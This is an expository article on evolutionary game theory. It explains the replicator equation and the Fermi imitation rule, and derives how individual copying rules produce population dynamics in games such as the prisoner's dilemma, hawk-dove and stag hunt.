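# Replicator Dynamics and the Fermi Rule: Predicting Cooperation in Large Well-Mixed Populations

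## What are the replicator equation and the Fermi rule?

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population when those with higher payoffs become more common. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it to biology in the 1970s. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe two interpretations of its models. In the genetic interpretation, individuals inherit their strategies, and successful individuals leave more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, individuals copy others who are doing better, which requires far less reasoning than classical game theory assumes.

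The replicator equation tracks the share of each strategy in a very large population over time. The Fermi rule is a formula for the chance that one individual copies another, given what each has earned. Both are standard tools for working out how much cooperation survives among individuals who may each earn more by not cooperating.

### The games

Two players meet, and each either cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R, and if both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff" S.

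| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator earns | R | S |
| a defector earns | T | P |

Two cooperators do better than two defectors in all the games below, so R is larger than P. The type of game depends on whether defecting is the better response to a cooperator (T > R) and whether it is the better response to a defector (P > S).

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the usual story, the police separate two suspects and offer each a much shorter sentence for confessing and incriminating the other. Cooperating means staying silent, and defecting means confessing. Both suspects therefore confess, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

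In the hawk-dove game, two doves share food, a hawk takes most of it from a dove, and two hawks fight and get nothing. Many authors call it the snowdrift game and describe two drivers stuck on either side of a drift. Each driver would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The best move is the opposite of what the other player does.

The stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, rewards players for doing the same as each other. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by defecting on a cooperator, but a hunter who goes after the stag risks having a partner who goes after a hare.

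The remaining game is the harmony game, in which cooperating gives the highest payoff whatever the other player does. There is no dilemma in this game, and it is included mainly for completeness.

Setting R = 1 and P = 0 leaves only T and S to vary, which makes the map easy to draw. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) varies T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, so each of the four games fills one quarter of a square. The three games used as examples from here on are at the centres of their quarters.

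What drives change in all of them is the payoff gap Δ, the average payoff of a cooperator minus that of a defector. If a share x of the population cooperates and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, a cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. Subtracting gives

Δ = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P).

| Game | T | S | Payoff gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
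| Hawk-dove | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 − x |
| Stag hunt | 1/2 | −1/2 | x − 1/2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns half a point less than a defector however many others cooperate. The gap is constant because of the chosen payoffs. With T = 2 and S = −1/2, it would be −(1 + x)/2, and cooperators would fall further behind as their number grew. In hawk-dove, cooperators earn more than defectors while they are in the minority and less once they are in the majority. The stag hunt has the same gap with the sign reversed.

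### A well-mixed, infinite population

Two modelling assumptions turn these pairwise payoffs into something one can write an equation about.

The population is well-mixed, meaning every individual is equally likely to meet, and to copy, every other. This leaves out neighbourhoods, which can matter a great deal. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke (1998) put players on a grid, had each play with its four nearest neighbours and itself, and set R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b. In a large well-mixed population, the payoff gap would be x(1 − b), which is negative for every b above 1, and cooperation would die out. On the grid, with a little noise in the copying, cooperators survived in scattered colonies until b reached about 1.85. A cooperator inside a colony meets mostly other cooperators, an advantage it would lose in a well-mixed population.

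The population is also infinite, or large enough to treat as infinite, which removes chance. In a group of twenty, lucky encounters can spread a losing strategy widely, and a single cooperator among defectors has a small probability of taking over even in a prisoner's dilemma. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) approximates such a process for large populations and finds that its random part is inversely proportional to the square root of population size, so a population a hundred times larger has a tenth of the noise. A large population also makes it negligible that nobody plays against themselves. In a stag hunt among twenty people, a cooperator has one fewer cooperative partner than a defector has, which moves the break-even point of the running game from ten cooperators to eleven, but in a population of a million the correction is too small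 to matter.

### The replicator equation

Suppose there are n strategies, with shares x₁ to xₙ that add up to 1. Write πᵢ for the average payoff of strategy i in the current population and φ for the average payoff of everybody, x₁π₁ + … + xₙπₙ. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − φ).

The left side is how fast the share of strategy i changes. The bracket is how much better the strategy does than the average, so the strategy spreads when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The factor xᵢ is there because a strategy spreads only through those who already have it, so a strategy with no users stays at zero however well it would do.

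With two strategies one share is enough. The average payoff is φ = xπ_C + (1 − x)π_D, where π_C and π_D are the payoffs of cooperators and defectors, so a cooperator's advantage over the average is π_C − φ = (1 − x)(π_C − π_D) = (1 − x)Δ. The equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ.

The sign of Δ gives the direction of change. The product x(1 − x) measures how often cooperators and defectors meet. It peaks at 1/4 when the population is evenly split and is zero when everyone is alike. In the running prisoner's dilemma, Δ is −1/2 at every x, but the share of cooperators falls at a rate of 1/8 when x = 1/2 and only about 0.005 when x = 0.01.

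Taylor and Jonker (1978) first wrote down the replicator equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Maynard Smith and Price had already defined an evolutionarily stable state, roughly one in which a small group of deviants does worse than everybody else. People were discussing how populations move towards such states, but they had no law of motion. Taylor and Jonker derived one by counting offspring. If the users of strategy i multiply at a rate rᵢ and the whole population multiplies at the average rate, then the share of strategy i grows at the difference between the two rates. Replacing the growth rates with payoffs gives the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker acknowledged that exponential growth was just the easiest hypothesis, and that other ways of turning fitness into growth might change which states are stable. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the equation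 in 1983.

In their review *Evolutionary game theory*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) list four assumptions behind the replicator equation: an infinite population, random meetings, no mutation, and change that is linear in the payoff difference, so that doubling a strategy's advantage makes it spread twice as fast. They regard linearity as the core of the definition. The Fermi rule is not linear in the payoff difference.

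### The Fermi rule

The Fermi rule concerns a single act of copying. In Cardillo and Masuda's version every agent plays every other and averages its payoffs. Chance then picks two agents, one to reconsider its strategy and one to serve as its model. The first agent adopts the model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (model's payoff − own payoff))),

after which everyone's payoffs go back to zero and a new round begins. The number β, zero or larger, is the selection intensity. The name comes from physics, where the same S-shaped curve, the Fermi function, describes how particles fill energy levels and β plays the part of an inverse temperature.

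| Model's payoff minus own payoff | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of copying, β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Probability of copying, β = 10 | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 0.99995 |

In the middle column, where two agents earn the same, the first copies the second half the time at any β. This changes nothing if they play the same strategy. If they play different ones, the switch is equally likely in either direction, so it has no effect on the population on average. The left-hand column matters more. At β = 1, an agent that earns a full point more than the agent it might copy still gives up the better strategy about one time in four. At β = 10, it does so about once in 22,000 times.

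In the running prisoner's dilemma example, the payoff difference is only half a point. At β = 1, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.62, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.38. At β = 10, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007.

### What selection intensity means

β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0 they have no effect, and every decision is a coin toss. When β is very large the curve turns into a step: agents copy anyone who earns more and no one who earns less, and, as Traulsen and Hauert point out, an arbitrarily small difference then has the same effect as a huge one. For small β the curve is close to a straight line, 1/2 + β × difference / 4, and copying responds to payoffs in proportion.

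The value of β means little without the scale of the payoffs. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that, under the Fermi rule, adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, while multiplying every payoff by a factor has the same effect as multiplying β by it. For example, the prisoner's dilemma that Roca and colleagues use has R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Subtracting 1 from each payoff and halving the result gives R = 1, S = −1/2, T = 2 and P = 0. Copying at β = 1 with the original payoffs is identical to copying at β = 2 with the new ones. So β = 10 is strong selection for the running games, whose payoffs are around one, but would be weak selection for a game whose payoffs are hundredths of a point.

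The replicator equation has no such parameter. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* works through a hawk-dove game with payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, which are double those of the running hawk-dove game. At x = 3/5, the share of cooperators falls at a speed of 0.048, against 0.024 in the running game. With doubled payoffs, the population follows the same path to the same equilibrium in half the time. Under the Fermi rule, doubling the payoffs makes agents less likely to make the worse choice. At x = 3/5 and β = 10, the probability that a cooperator copies a defector it compares itself with rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

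Many papers write w for selection intensity, but its meaning varies. Traulsen and Hauert use it both for the Fermi rule's β and in the Moran process, a model from population genetics in which a parent is drawn with probability proportional to its fitness and its strategy replaces that of a random individual. Fitness there is 1 − w + w × payoff, so payoffs have no effect at w = 0 and fully determine fitness at w = 1. Fitness must stay positive, which caps w when payoffs can be negative. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns −1/2, so w must stay below 2/3. Adding a constant to all payoffs would remove the cap, but it would also change the dynamics, which it does not do under the Fermi rule.

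### Where the rule came from

The S-shaped curve in the Fermi rule entered game theory as a rule for choosing among options rather than copying others. *Population Games* (Blume, 1995) describes a "log-linear choice rule" that Blume had introduced in 1993 for players who interact only with neighbours, and traces the idea of random choice back to the psychologist Thurstone in 1927. When revising its choice, a player compares the expected payoffs of its own options and picks one at random, with weights that grow exponentially with payoff. With two options, this gives the Fermi curve. Because Blume's player doesn't need anyone to imitate, it may start cooperating in a population where everyone defects, which an agent under the Fermi rule cannot do.

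Szabó and Tőke used the curve to model imitation. A randomly chosen player on their grid picks a random neighbour and adopts its strategy with the Fermi probability. Their formula uses a noise level K, which they introduced "to permit irrational choices", instead of the now usual β, with β = 1/K. Their payoffs are totals over several games rather than averages, so their K = 0.1 corresponds to β = 10 in the formula but is not the same strength of selection as β = 10 here. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco then used the function in a finite well-mixed population, calling it "pairwise comparison", to cover every intensity of selection from pure chance to strict imitation of the better-off player.

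### An equation for populations, a rule for individuals

The replicator equation gives the rate at which x changes but doesn't specify what any one individual does. Taylor and Jonker allowed that individuals might switch to strategies that are doing well or might leave offspring who resemble them. The Fermi rule gives only the probability of one switch, so comparing it with the replicator equation takes a derivation that adds up the average effect of very many acts of copying as the population grows without limit.

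Roca and colleagues hold that the choice of update rule does not generally change the outcome in a well-mixed population. Cardillo and Masuda found that it can when some agents are committed. A committed agent always plays the same strategy regardless of its payoff, but others can still interact with it and copy it. With enough committed cooperators, the replicator equation led to full cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma, while the Fermi rule did not.

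## What does the replicator equation predict when nobody is committed?

With two strategies, the single number x describes the whole population, so every possible state lies on a line from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The phase portrait marks the rest points on this line, where dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ is zero, and uses arrows to show which way x moves between them. The arrow points right where dx/dt is positive, meaning the share of cooperators is growing, and left where it is negative. Checking the sign at one value of x between each pair of neighbouring rest points is enough, because dx/dt cannot change sign without passing through zero.

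The phase portrait shows everything except how long the population takes to move. If cooperation increases at x = 0.3, it increases every time the population is at 0.3, so the population can never reverse direction and must approach a rest point. With three strategies, the population need not settle, and *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) shows that in some versions of rock-scissors-paper it circles forever.

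### Rest points

The product x(1 − x)Δ is zero when one of its factors is. The first two factors give x = 0 and x = 1, where everyone plays the same strategy and copying changes nothing. The payoff gap gives the remaining one. Setting x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P) to zero and solving for x,

x* = (P − S) / (R − S − T + P).

The mixed rest point describes a real population only if it lies between 0 and 1. The payoff gap can be written as Δ = (1 − x)(S − P) − x(T − R), where S − P is the advantage of cooperating against a defector and T − R is the advantage of defecting against a cooperator. If both advantages are positive or both are negative, the two terms have opposite signs and cancel at some mixture. If one is positive and the other negative, one strategy earns more against both cooperators and defectors, and no mixture is at rest.

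In the running prisoner's dilemma example, S − P = −1/2 and T − R = 1/2, so the denominator of x* is zero and x* is undefined. This is correct because the gap is −1/2 everywhere and therefore never zero. With T = 2, the formula gives x* = −1, which is outside the possible range of 0 to 1.

### The stability test

If chance pushes the population a small distance ε away from a rest point, ε then changes at a rate of about slope × ε, because the graph of dx/dt against x is nearly a straight line close to that point. The disturbance therefore changes roughly as exp(slope × t), so the rest point is stable if the slope is negative and unstable if it is positive.

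The slope of x(1 − x)Δ is (1 − 2x)Δ + x(1 − x)Δ′, where Δ′ = R − S − T + P is the slope of the payoff gap itself. At the three rest points this comes to

- S − P at x = 0,
- T − R at x = 1,
- x*(1 − x*)Δ′ at x*.

So full defection is stable if P > S, and full cooperation is stable if R > T. The mixture is stable whenever both of these are unstable (Hauert 2004, *Well-mixed populations*). In the drawings below, filled circles are stable rest points and empty circles are unstable ones. The harmony game is at the centre of its quarter of the map, with T = S = 1/2 and a gap of +1/2.

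| Game | Portrait from x = 0 to x = 1 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 1/2 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | ● ← ← ← ○ | −1/2 | not a rest point | 1/2 |
| Hawk-dove | ○ → ● ← ○ | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| Stag hunt | ● ← ○ → ● | −1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Harmony | ○ → → → ● | 1/2 | not a rest point | −1/2 |

When the slope is exactly zero, it doesn't determine stability, so we have to check the sign of dx/dt. This happens with the payoffs Szabó and Tőke used on their grid, where S = P = 0. Defection still wins in a well-mixed population, but dx/dt = −(T − 1)x²(1 − x), so once cooperators are rare, x falls roughly like 1/t instead of exponentially. If R = T as well as S = P, the payoff gap is zero at every x, so every state is a rest point.

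### The four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection takes over unless everyone starts out cooperating, while in the harmony game, cooperation takes over as long as at least a few players start out cooperating.

In hawk-dove, every mixed population moves towards one half, and small deviations from it halve about every 2.8 time units. Other payoffs give a different equilibrium. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, works through a snowdrift game in which two players each receive 40 dollars if at least one of them pays a fee of 30, which they split if both are willing. Paying alone earns 10 dollars more than when nobody pays, and refusing when the other player is willing saves 15, so the equilibrium is x* = 10/(10 + 15), or 40% cooperators.

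Players in this mixture earn 16 dollars each on average, compared with 25 in a population of cooperators. In the running hawk-dove game, the corresponding payoffs are 3/4 and 1. Everyone would gain if all cooperated, but a defector in a population of cooperators would earn even more.

The stag hunt has a tipping point at one half, so a population that starts with 51% cooperators ends up cooperating and one that starts with 49% ends up defecting. Both get there slowly, because cooperation and defection have nearly equal payoffs near the tipping point. A population that starts with 60% cooperators reaches 90% after 7.5 time units, while one that starts with 51% takes 16.8.

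The running stag hunt is symmetric, so cooperation and defection each win from half of the starting points. Traulsen and Hauert call the strategy that wins from more starting points risk dominant, and cooperation is risk dominant when R + S > T + P. Cooperation can fall far short of this condition even when mutual cooperation pays best. In one of Sigmund's examples, two players get 2 each for coordinating on one strategy and 1 each for coordinating on the other, but a player who tries the better strategy alone loses 100. The tipping point is 101/103, so the better strategy spreads only if more than 98% of the population already use it.

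### How fast cooperation disappears

In the running prisoner's dilemma the gap is constant and the equation has an exact solution. The easiest route is through the odds r = x/(1 − x), the number of cooperators per defector. Dividing dx/dt by (1 − x)² gives the rate of change of r, and most of the factors cancel:

dr/dt = rΔ.

Sigmund calls the general version, for any two strategies, the quotient rule. With Δ = −1/2 the odds simply decay, r(t) = r₀ exp(−t/2), where r₀ is their starting value. Turning the odds back into a share gives

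x(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(t/2) / r₀).

The share of cooperators falls along a logistic curve, the same S-shape that describes the spread of a new product or a disease, but in reverse. The odds, meaning the ratio of cooperators to defectors, are 9 when 90% cooperate and 1/9 when 10% do. Shrinking the odds by that factor of 81 takes 2 × ln 81, or about 8.8 time units. The fall from 99% to 90% takes 4.8 units, as does the fall from 10% to 1%. One time unit is how long a one-point payoff advantage takes to multiply a strategy's odds by e, about 2.7. Its length in days or generations depends on what the model describes.

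The predicted share of cooperators never quite reaches zero. Starting from 90%, it drops to one in a million after 32 time units, when a real population of a million would have one cooperator left.

The running example belongs to a common family of games in which a cooperator pays a cost (here 1/2) to give the other player a benefit (here 3/2). Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2012), in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, show that the benefit drops out of the replicator equation. Cooperators and defectors receive it equally often, so cooperators earn less than defectors by exactly the cost. They solved the equation numerically for a population that started with 95% cooperators, with a cost of 0.3 and a benefit six times as large. By time 25 almost no cooperators were left, and the exact formula gives 1%.

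In a prisoner's dilemma outside this family, the gap varies with x, so the curve is no longer exactly logistic. With T = 2 and S = −1/2, x takes about 6.0 time units to fall from 90% to 10%.

### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

In classical game theory, the states that should last are the Nash equilibria, in which nobody could earn more by switching strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. With two strategies, x = 0 is a Nash equilibrium if S ≤ P, x = 1 is one if T ≤ R, and a mixture is one if Δ = 0.

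Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. The states x = 0 and x = 1 are always rest points. At a mixed equilibrium, Δ must be zero, since otherwise users of the worse strategy would gain by switching, and Δ = 0 makes dx/dt zero. But not every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is a rest point only because there are no defectors to copy, even though any player would earn half a point more by defecting.

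Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. If a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, it must be x = 0 or x = 1, with the missing strategy earning strictly more than the one in use. Payoffs change smoothly with x, so the missing strategy would still earn more after a few individuals had adopted it, and it would spread. The rest point is therefore not stable. Again the converse is false. The stag hunt's tipping point, x = 1/2, is a Nash equilibrium because both strategies earn the same there and nobody has a reason to switch, but it is unstable because even the smallest disturbance grows.

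A strict Nash equilibrium, in which a player who switches alone earns less, is always stable, because S < P makes the slope at x = 0 negative and T < R makes the slope at x = 1 negative. But a stable point need not be a strict equilibrium. At the hawk-dove mixture, cooperators and defectors earn the same, so a player loses nothing by switching.

Maynard Smith and Price's idea of evolutionary stability, which requires that a small group of deviants do worse than the residents, fits the replicator equation more closely. No deviant may do better against the residents than the residents do against each other, and if a deviant does equally well, the residents must do better against it than it does against its own kind.

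With two strategies, evolutionary stability and stability under the replicator equation are the same thing, which Taylor and Jonker note without writing out the proof. It is short. Someone who cooperates with probability p, in a population where a share x cooperates, earns the defector's payoff plus pΔ(x). Hofbauer and Sigmund give a theorem by which a state y is evolutionarily stable exactly when playing y earns more than playing x, in every population x close to y. For two strategies that condition is

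(y − x)Δ(x) > 0 for every x near y, other than y itself.

So the payoff gap must be positive just below y and negative just above it. These are exactly the conditions for the arrows to point at y from both sides, and the converse also holds. At the hawk-dove mixture, the left-hand side is (1/2 − x)², which is positive for every x other than 1/2. At the stag hunt's tipping point, it is −(1/2 − x)², so the middle state loses to every alternative.

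The equivalence fails with three strategies. Taylor and Jonker built a game with a mixed state that is stable but not evolutionarily stable, in which the three strategies have shares of 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35. A group of deviants who use only two of the strategies, in a ratio of 18 to 17, earns more on average than the residents. But one of those two strategies earns much more than the other, so the ratio changes and the population spirals back to its original state. The deviants could succeed only by sharing their gains. No general classification of the replication dynamics exists yet for more than three strategies, according to *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026).

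### Which payoff changes matter

Adding the same amount to both payoffs in a column of the payoff table, such as R and T, rewards players for meeting a cooperator whatever they do themselves. R − T stays the same, so Δ and the replicator equation do too. The game theorist Jörgen Weibull called these changes "local shifts", and *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) calls them gauge transformations, a term from physics. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) points out that they also have no effect under any rule that depends only on differences between average payoffs. The Fermi rule is one of these in a large well-mixed population.

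A column shift can remove the dilemma from a game without changing its replicator dynamics. Subtracting 2 from R and T in the running prisoner's dilemma gives R = −1, T = −1/2, S = −1/2 and P = 0. Mutual defection is now the best outcome for both players, so the game is no longer a dilemma, but the share of cooperators still falls along the same logistic curve. The replicator equation describes which strategy spreads, but judging whether that is bad for the players requires the payoffs themselves.

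Giving every cooperator a bonus of 0.6 raises both R and S, which changes the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors from −0.5 to +0.1 and reverses the outcome.

Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number k multiplies dx/dt by k at every x. This changes only the time scale, as with the doubled hawk-dove payoffs earlier. Masuda (2013) notes this for the replicator equation in general in *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals*. A negative k would reverse all the arrows, which is why the hawk-dove and stag hunt portraits are mirror images with stable and unstable points exchanged. Under the Fermi rule, however, the speed does not grow in proportion to the payoffs.

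### What extinction in the prisoner's dilemma means

In the running prisoner's dilemma, the population's average payoff is exactly x, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as the share of cooperators falls from 90% to 10%. Defectors still spread, because they always earn half a point more than cooperators and the equation does not favour what is good for the group.

The prediction assumes that strategies spread only from players who already use them. Hofbauer and Sigmund also consider a replicator equation with a small, steady inflow of every strategy. With an inflow of 0.01 per time unit, cooperators in the running game level off at about 2% instead of vanishing. Committed cooperators have a larger effect.

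It also assumes that the payoffs include everything the players care about. Sigmund points out that concern for the other player doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the payoffs are supposed to reflect it already. If players value each other's gains enough to prefer cooperating to defecting, they are playing a different game.

The prediction also assumes that players meet only once. Sigmund repeats a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are ten times those of the running game, for m rounds on average, and has Tit for Tat compete with constant defection. A Tit for Tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two such players always cooperate, while a defector can exploit a Tit for Tat player only in the first round. If m is above 3/2, the population has a tipping point, as in a stag hunt, where a fraction 1/(2m − 2) of players use Tit for Tat. With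 ten rounds, Tit for Tat takes over if more than about 5.6% of the population use it initially.

Random meeting matters just as much. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias took the payoffs that had wiped out cooperation in their well-mixed population and placed 1,000 agents on networks with an average of four neighbours each. At each step, one random agent gave up its strategy and its neighbours competed to replace it, with the strategy whose users were doing better more likely to win. After a million steps, the median share of cooperators over 100 runs was 79% on a regular network and 66% on a random one. The benefit of cooperation was six times its cost, and the theory they were testing requires this ratio to exceed the average number of neighbours for cooperation to be favoured. The condition would fail with ten neighbours per agent, and it fails in a large well-mixed population because everyone is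 everyone's neighbour.

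## How does individual copying lead to these equations, and when do they agree?

A copying rule gives the chance that one agent switches strategy. The equation for the whole population comes from taking the rate at which the number of cooperators rises by one and subtracting the rate at which it falls by one.

### From single switches to a differential equation

Take a population of N agents, of whom i cooperate, so that x = i/N. In each round, chance picks a focal agent, who may switch, and a model, whom the focal agent may copy. If both already play the same strategy, nothing changes. The number of cooperators rises by one only if the focal agent is a defector, the model is a cooperator, and the focal agent copies the model. In a large population, chance picks such a pair with probability x(1 − x). If p₊ is the probability that the defector then copies the cooperator, the number of cooperators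 rises with probability

T₊ = x(1 − x)p₊.

The number of cooperators falls with probability T₋ = x(1 − x)p₋, where p₋ is the probability that a cooperator copies a defector it has met.

Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 agents cooperate in the running prisoner's dilemma, and that all follow the Fermi rule with β = 1. In 24% of rounds, a defector looks at a cooperator, which it copies with probability 0.38. In another 24%, a cooperator looks at a defector, which it copies with probability 0.62. The number of cooperators therefore rises in about 9% of rounds and falls in about 15%, so it drops by an average of 0.059 per round.

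One switch changes the share of cooperators by 1/N. If a unit of time is N rounds, so that each agent reconsiders once per unit on average, then the N and the 1/N cancel and the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = T₊ − T₋ = x(1 − x)(p₊ − p₋).

This is the mean dynamic. In the example, it lowers the share of cooperators from 60% to 54% in one unit of time, which is a thousand rounds.

The equation can leave out chance because a very large population goes through many rounds before x changes noticeably, so the actual numbers of rises and falls are close to the expected numbers. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) derive the same equation in *Mean Dynamics*, a textbook chapter on agent-based models, by taking the inflow of agents into a strategy minus the outflow. They add that it is a good approximation only over finite periods, in large populations where few agents reconsider their strategies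 at the same time.

Every rule in which agents pick their role models at random has the same factor x(1 − x), so these rules differ only in p₊ − p₋. Unless stated otherwise, agents below compare average payoffs, as if each had played against everybody.

### Copying in proportion to the payoff difference

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, set out to connect the replicator equation with models of finite populations. Their focal agent copies the model with probability

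1/2 + (w/2) × (model's payoff − own payoff) / Δmax,

where Δmax is the largest payoff difference the game allows and w, between 0 and 1, is the selection intensity. Dividing by Δmax keeps the result between 0 and 1.

For a defector looking at a cooperator, the payoff difference is the gap Δ, so p₊ = 1/2 + wΔ/(2Δmax). For a cooperator looking at a defector it is −Δ, so p₋ = 1/2 − wΔ/(2Δmax). When we subtract, the halves cancel, leaving

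dx/dt = (w/Δmax) x(1 − x)Δ.

This is the replicator equation multiplied by a constant, which affects only how fast the population moves.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, payoffs range from −1/2 to 3/2, so Δmax is 2. At w = 1, a defector copies a cooperator with probability 3/8, and a cooperator copies a defector with probability 5/8. Cooperators take 17.6 time units to fall from 90% to 10% of the population, twice as long as under the plain replicator equation. Doubling every payoff would not speed up this decline, because Δmax would double too.

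Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, considers two of these assumptions needlessly restrictive. One is that agents compare average payoffs, which they could learn only by playing many games. The other is that they sometimes copy someone who earns less. In his version, each agent plays a single game with a random partner. The focal agent copies the model only if the model earned more in its game, with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by Δmax.

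Suppose half the population cooperates in the running prisoner's dilemma. Then a cooperator has earned either 1 or −1/2, and a defector either 3/2 or 0, so there are four equally likely pairs of payoffs to compare.

| Cooperator earned | Defector earned | Who may copy the other | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | the cooperator | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | the defector | 1/2 |
| −1/2 | 3/2 | the cooperator | 1 |
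| −1/2 | 0 | the cooperator | 1/4 |

Averaging over the four rows gives p₊ = 1/8 and p₋ = 3/8. The difference is −1/4, the same as the 3/8 − 5/8 under the rule of Traulsen and his co-authors. The two rules therefore have the same mean dynamic, although agents switch half as often under Fontanari's rule.

The match does not depend on these numbers. In any single comparison, the chance of a switch to cooperation minus the chance of a switch to defection equals the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's, divided by Δmax. Averaged over all comparisons, this depends only on the difference between the two strategies' average payoffs, so good and bad luck in individual payoffs cancel. They cancel only because the copying probability is proportional to the payoff difference. Fontanari calls his proof elementary and admits that it is not rigorous. *When Less is More*, a 2025 study of deception,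 uses the same kind of copying, with liars and believers imitating only agents more successful than themselves.

Copying can lead to the replicator equation even when agents do not compare payoffs. Izquierdo and colleagues describe a rule under which an agent ignores its own payoff and copies another agent with a probability that rises in proportion to the other's payoff. Under another of their rules, the agent considers only its own payoff and is more likely to copy when that payoff is lower. Both rules give the replicator equation with a constant factor. We can therefore infer little about how a population's members decide from the fact that it follows the replicator equation.

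### The Moran process

In the Moran process, an individual's chance of becoming the parent is proportional to its fitness, which is f_C = 1 − w + wπ_C for cooperators and f_D = 1 − w + wπ_D for defectors. The population's average fitness is 1 − w + wφ, where φ is the average payoff.

The parent is a cooperator with probability x × f_C / (average fitness), and the individual it replaces is a defector with probability 1 − x. Multiplying the two gives T₊, and exchanging the strategies gives T₋. Since f_C − f_D = wΔ, the difference is

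dx/dt = w x(1 − x)Δ / (1 − w + wφ).

This is the adjusted replicator equation, which Maynard Smith introduced. It is the replicator equation with its right-hand side multiplied by w and divided by the average fitness. Because the population size is fixed, a strategy's growth depends on its fitness relative to the average, so the same payoff advantage has more effect when the average payoff is low.

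In the running prisoner's dilemma example, the average payoff is x, so at w = 1/2 the average fitness falls from 0.95 when 90% cooperate to 0.55 when 10% do. Lower average fitness speeds up the decline in cooperation, so the fall from 90% to 50% takes 7.6 time units and the fall from 50% to 10% takes 5.6. Under the standard equation, the two falls take equally long. Adding half a point to every payoff leaves Δ unchanged but raises average fitness, so the whole fall takes 17.6 time units instead of 13.2.

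Traulsen and colleagues compared the two equations with simulations of 200 agents in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. They started with 10% defectors and set w to 0.9. Defectors reach half the population after 7.3 time units under the standard equation and after 4.3 under the adjusted equation. The simulated averages of the linear copying rule and the Moran process followed their respective equations closely. Maynard Smith had asked which equation describes evolution better, and Traulsen and colleagues concluded in 2005 that it depends on the process at the level of individuals.

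The same paper objects that the Moran process needs global information, because each individual's chance of reproducing depends on everybody's fitness. Copying can lead to the adjusted equation without global information. Sandholm (2009), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes an agent who looks at randomly chosen opponents one at a time, copies each with probability proportional to that opponent's payoff, and stops once it has copied one. If payoffs are positive, the mean dynamic is the replicator equation divided by the average payoff. When the average payoff is low, the agent looks at more opponents before it copies one, but it still ends up copying somebody.

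### The Fermi rule

Under the Fermi rule, p₊ = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)) and p₋ = 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). Multiplying the top and bottom of p₊ by exp(βΔ/2), and those of p₋ by exp(−βΔ/2), gives both the same denominator:

p₊ − p₋ = [exp(βΔ/2) − exp(−βΔ/2)] / [exp(βΔ/2) + exp(−βΔ/2)].

The right-hand side is the definition of the hyperbolic tangent of βΔ/2, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2).

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin with a slope of 1. Traulsen and colleagues published this equation, with an added noise term for finite populations, in their 2006 paper on invasion and fixation.

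In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, Δ is always −1/2, so the tanh term is a constant, −tanh(β/4). Cooperation declines along the same logistic curve as under the replicator equation, and β affects only the speed of the decline.

### Why the phase portraits are the same

Claussen (2008), in *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics*, sets the three processes side by side. In each case, dx/dt is x(1 − x) times a factor that depends on the payoffs:

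| Process | Factor multiplying x(1 − x) | Copying odds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear copying | wΔ / Δmax | (Δmax + wΔ) / (Δmax − wΔ) |
| Moran process | wΔ / (1 − w + wφ) | f_C / f_D |
| Fermi rule | tanh(βΔ/2) | exp(βΔ) |

The copying odds are p₊ divided by p₋, or T₊ divided by T₋ for the Moran process, where nobody copies anyone.

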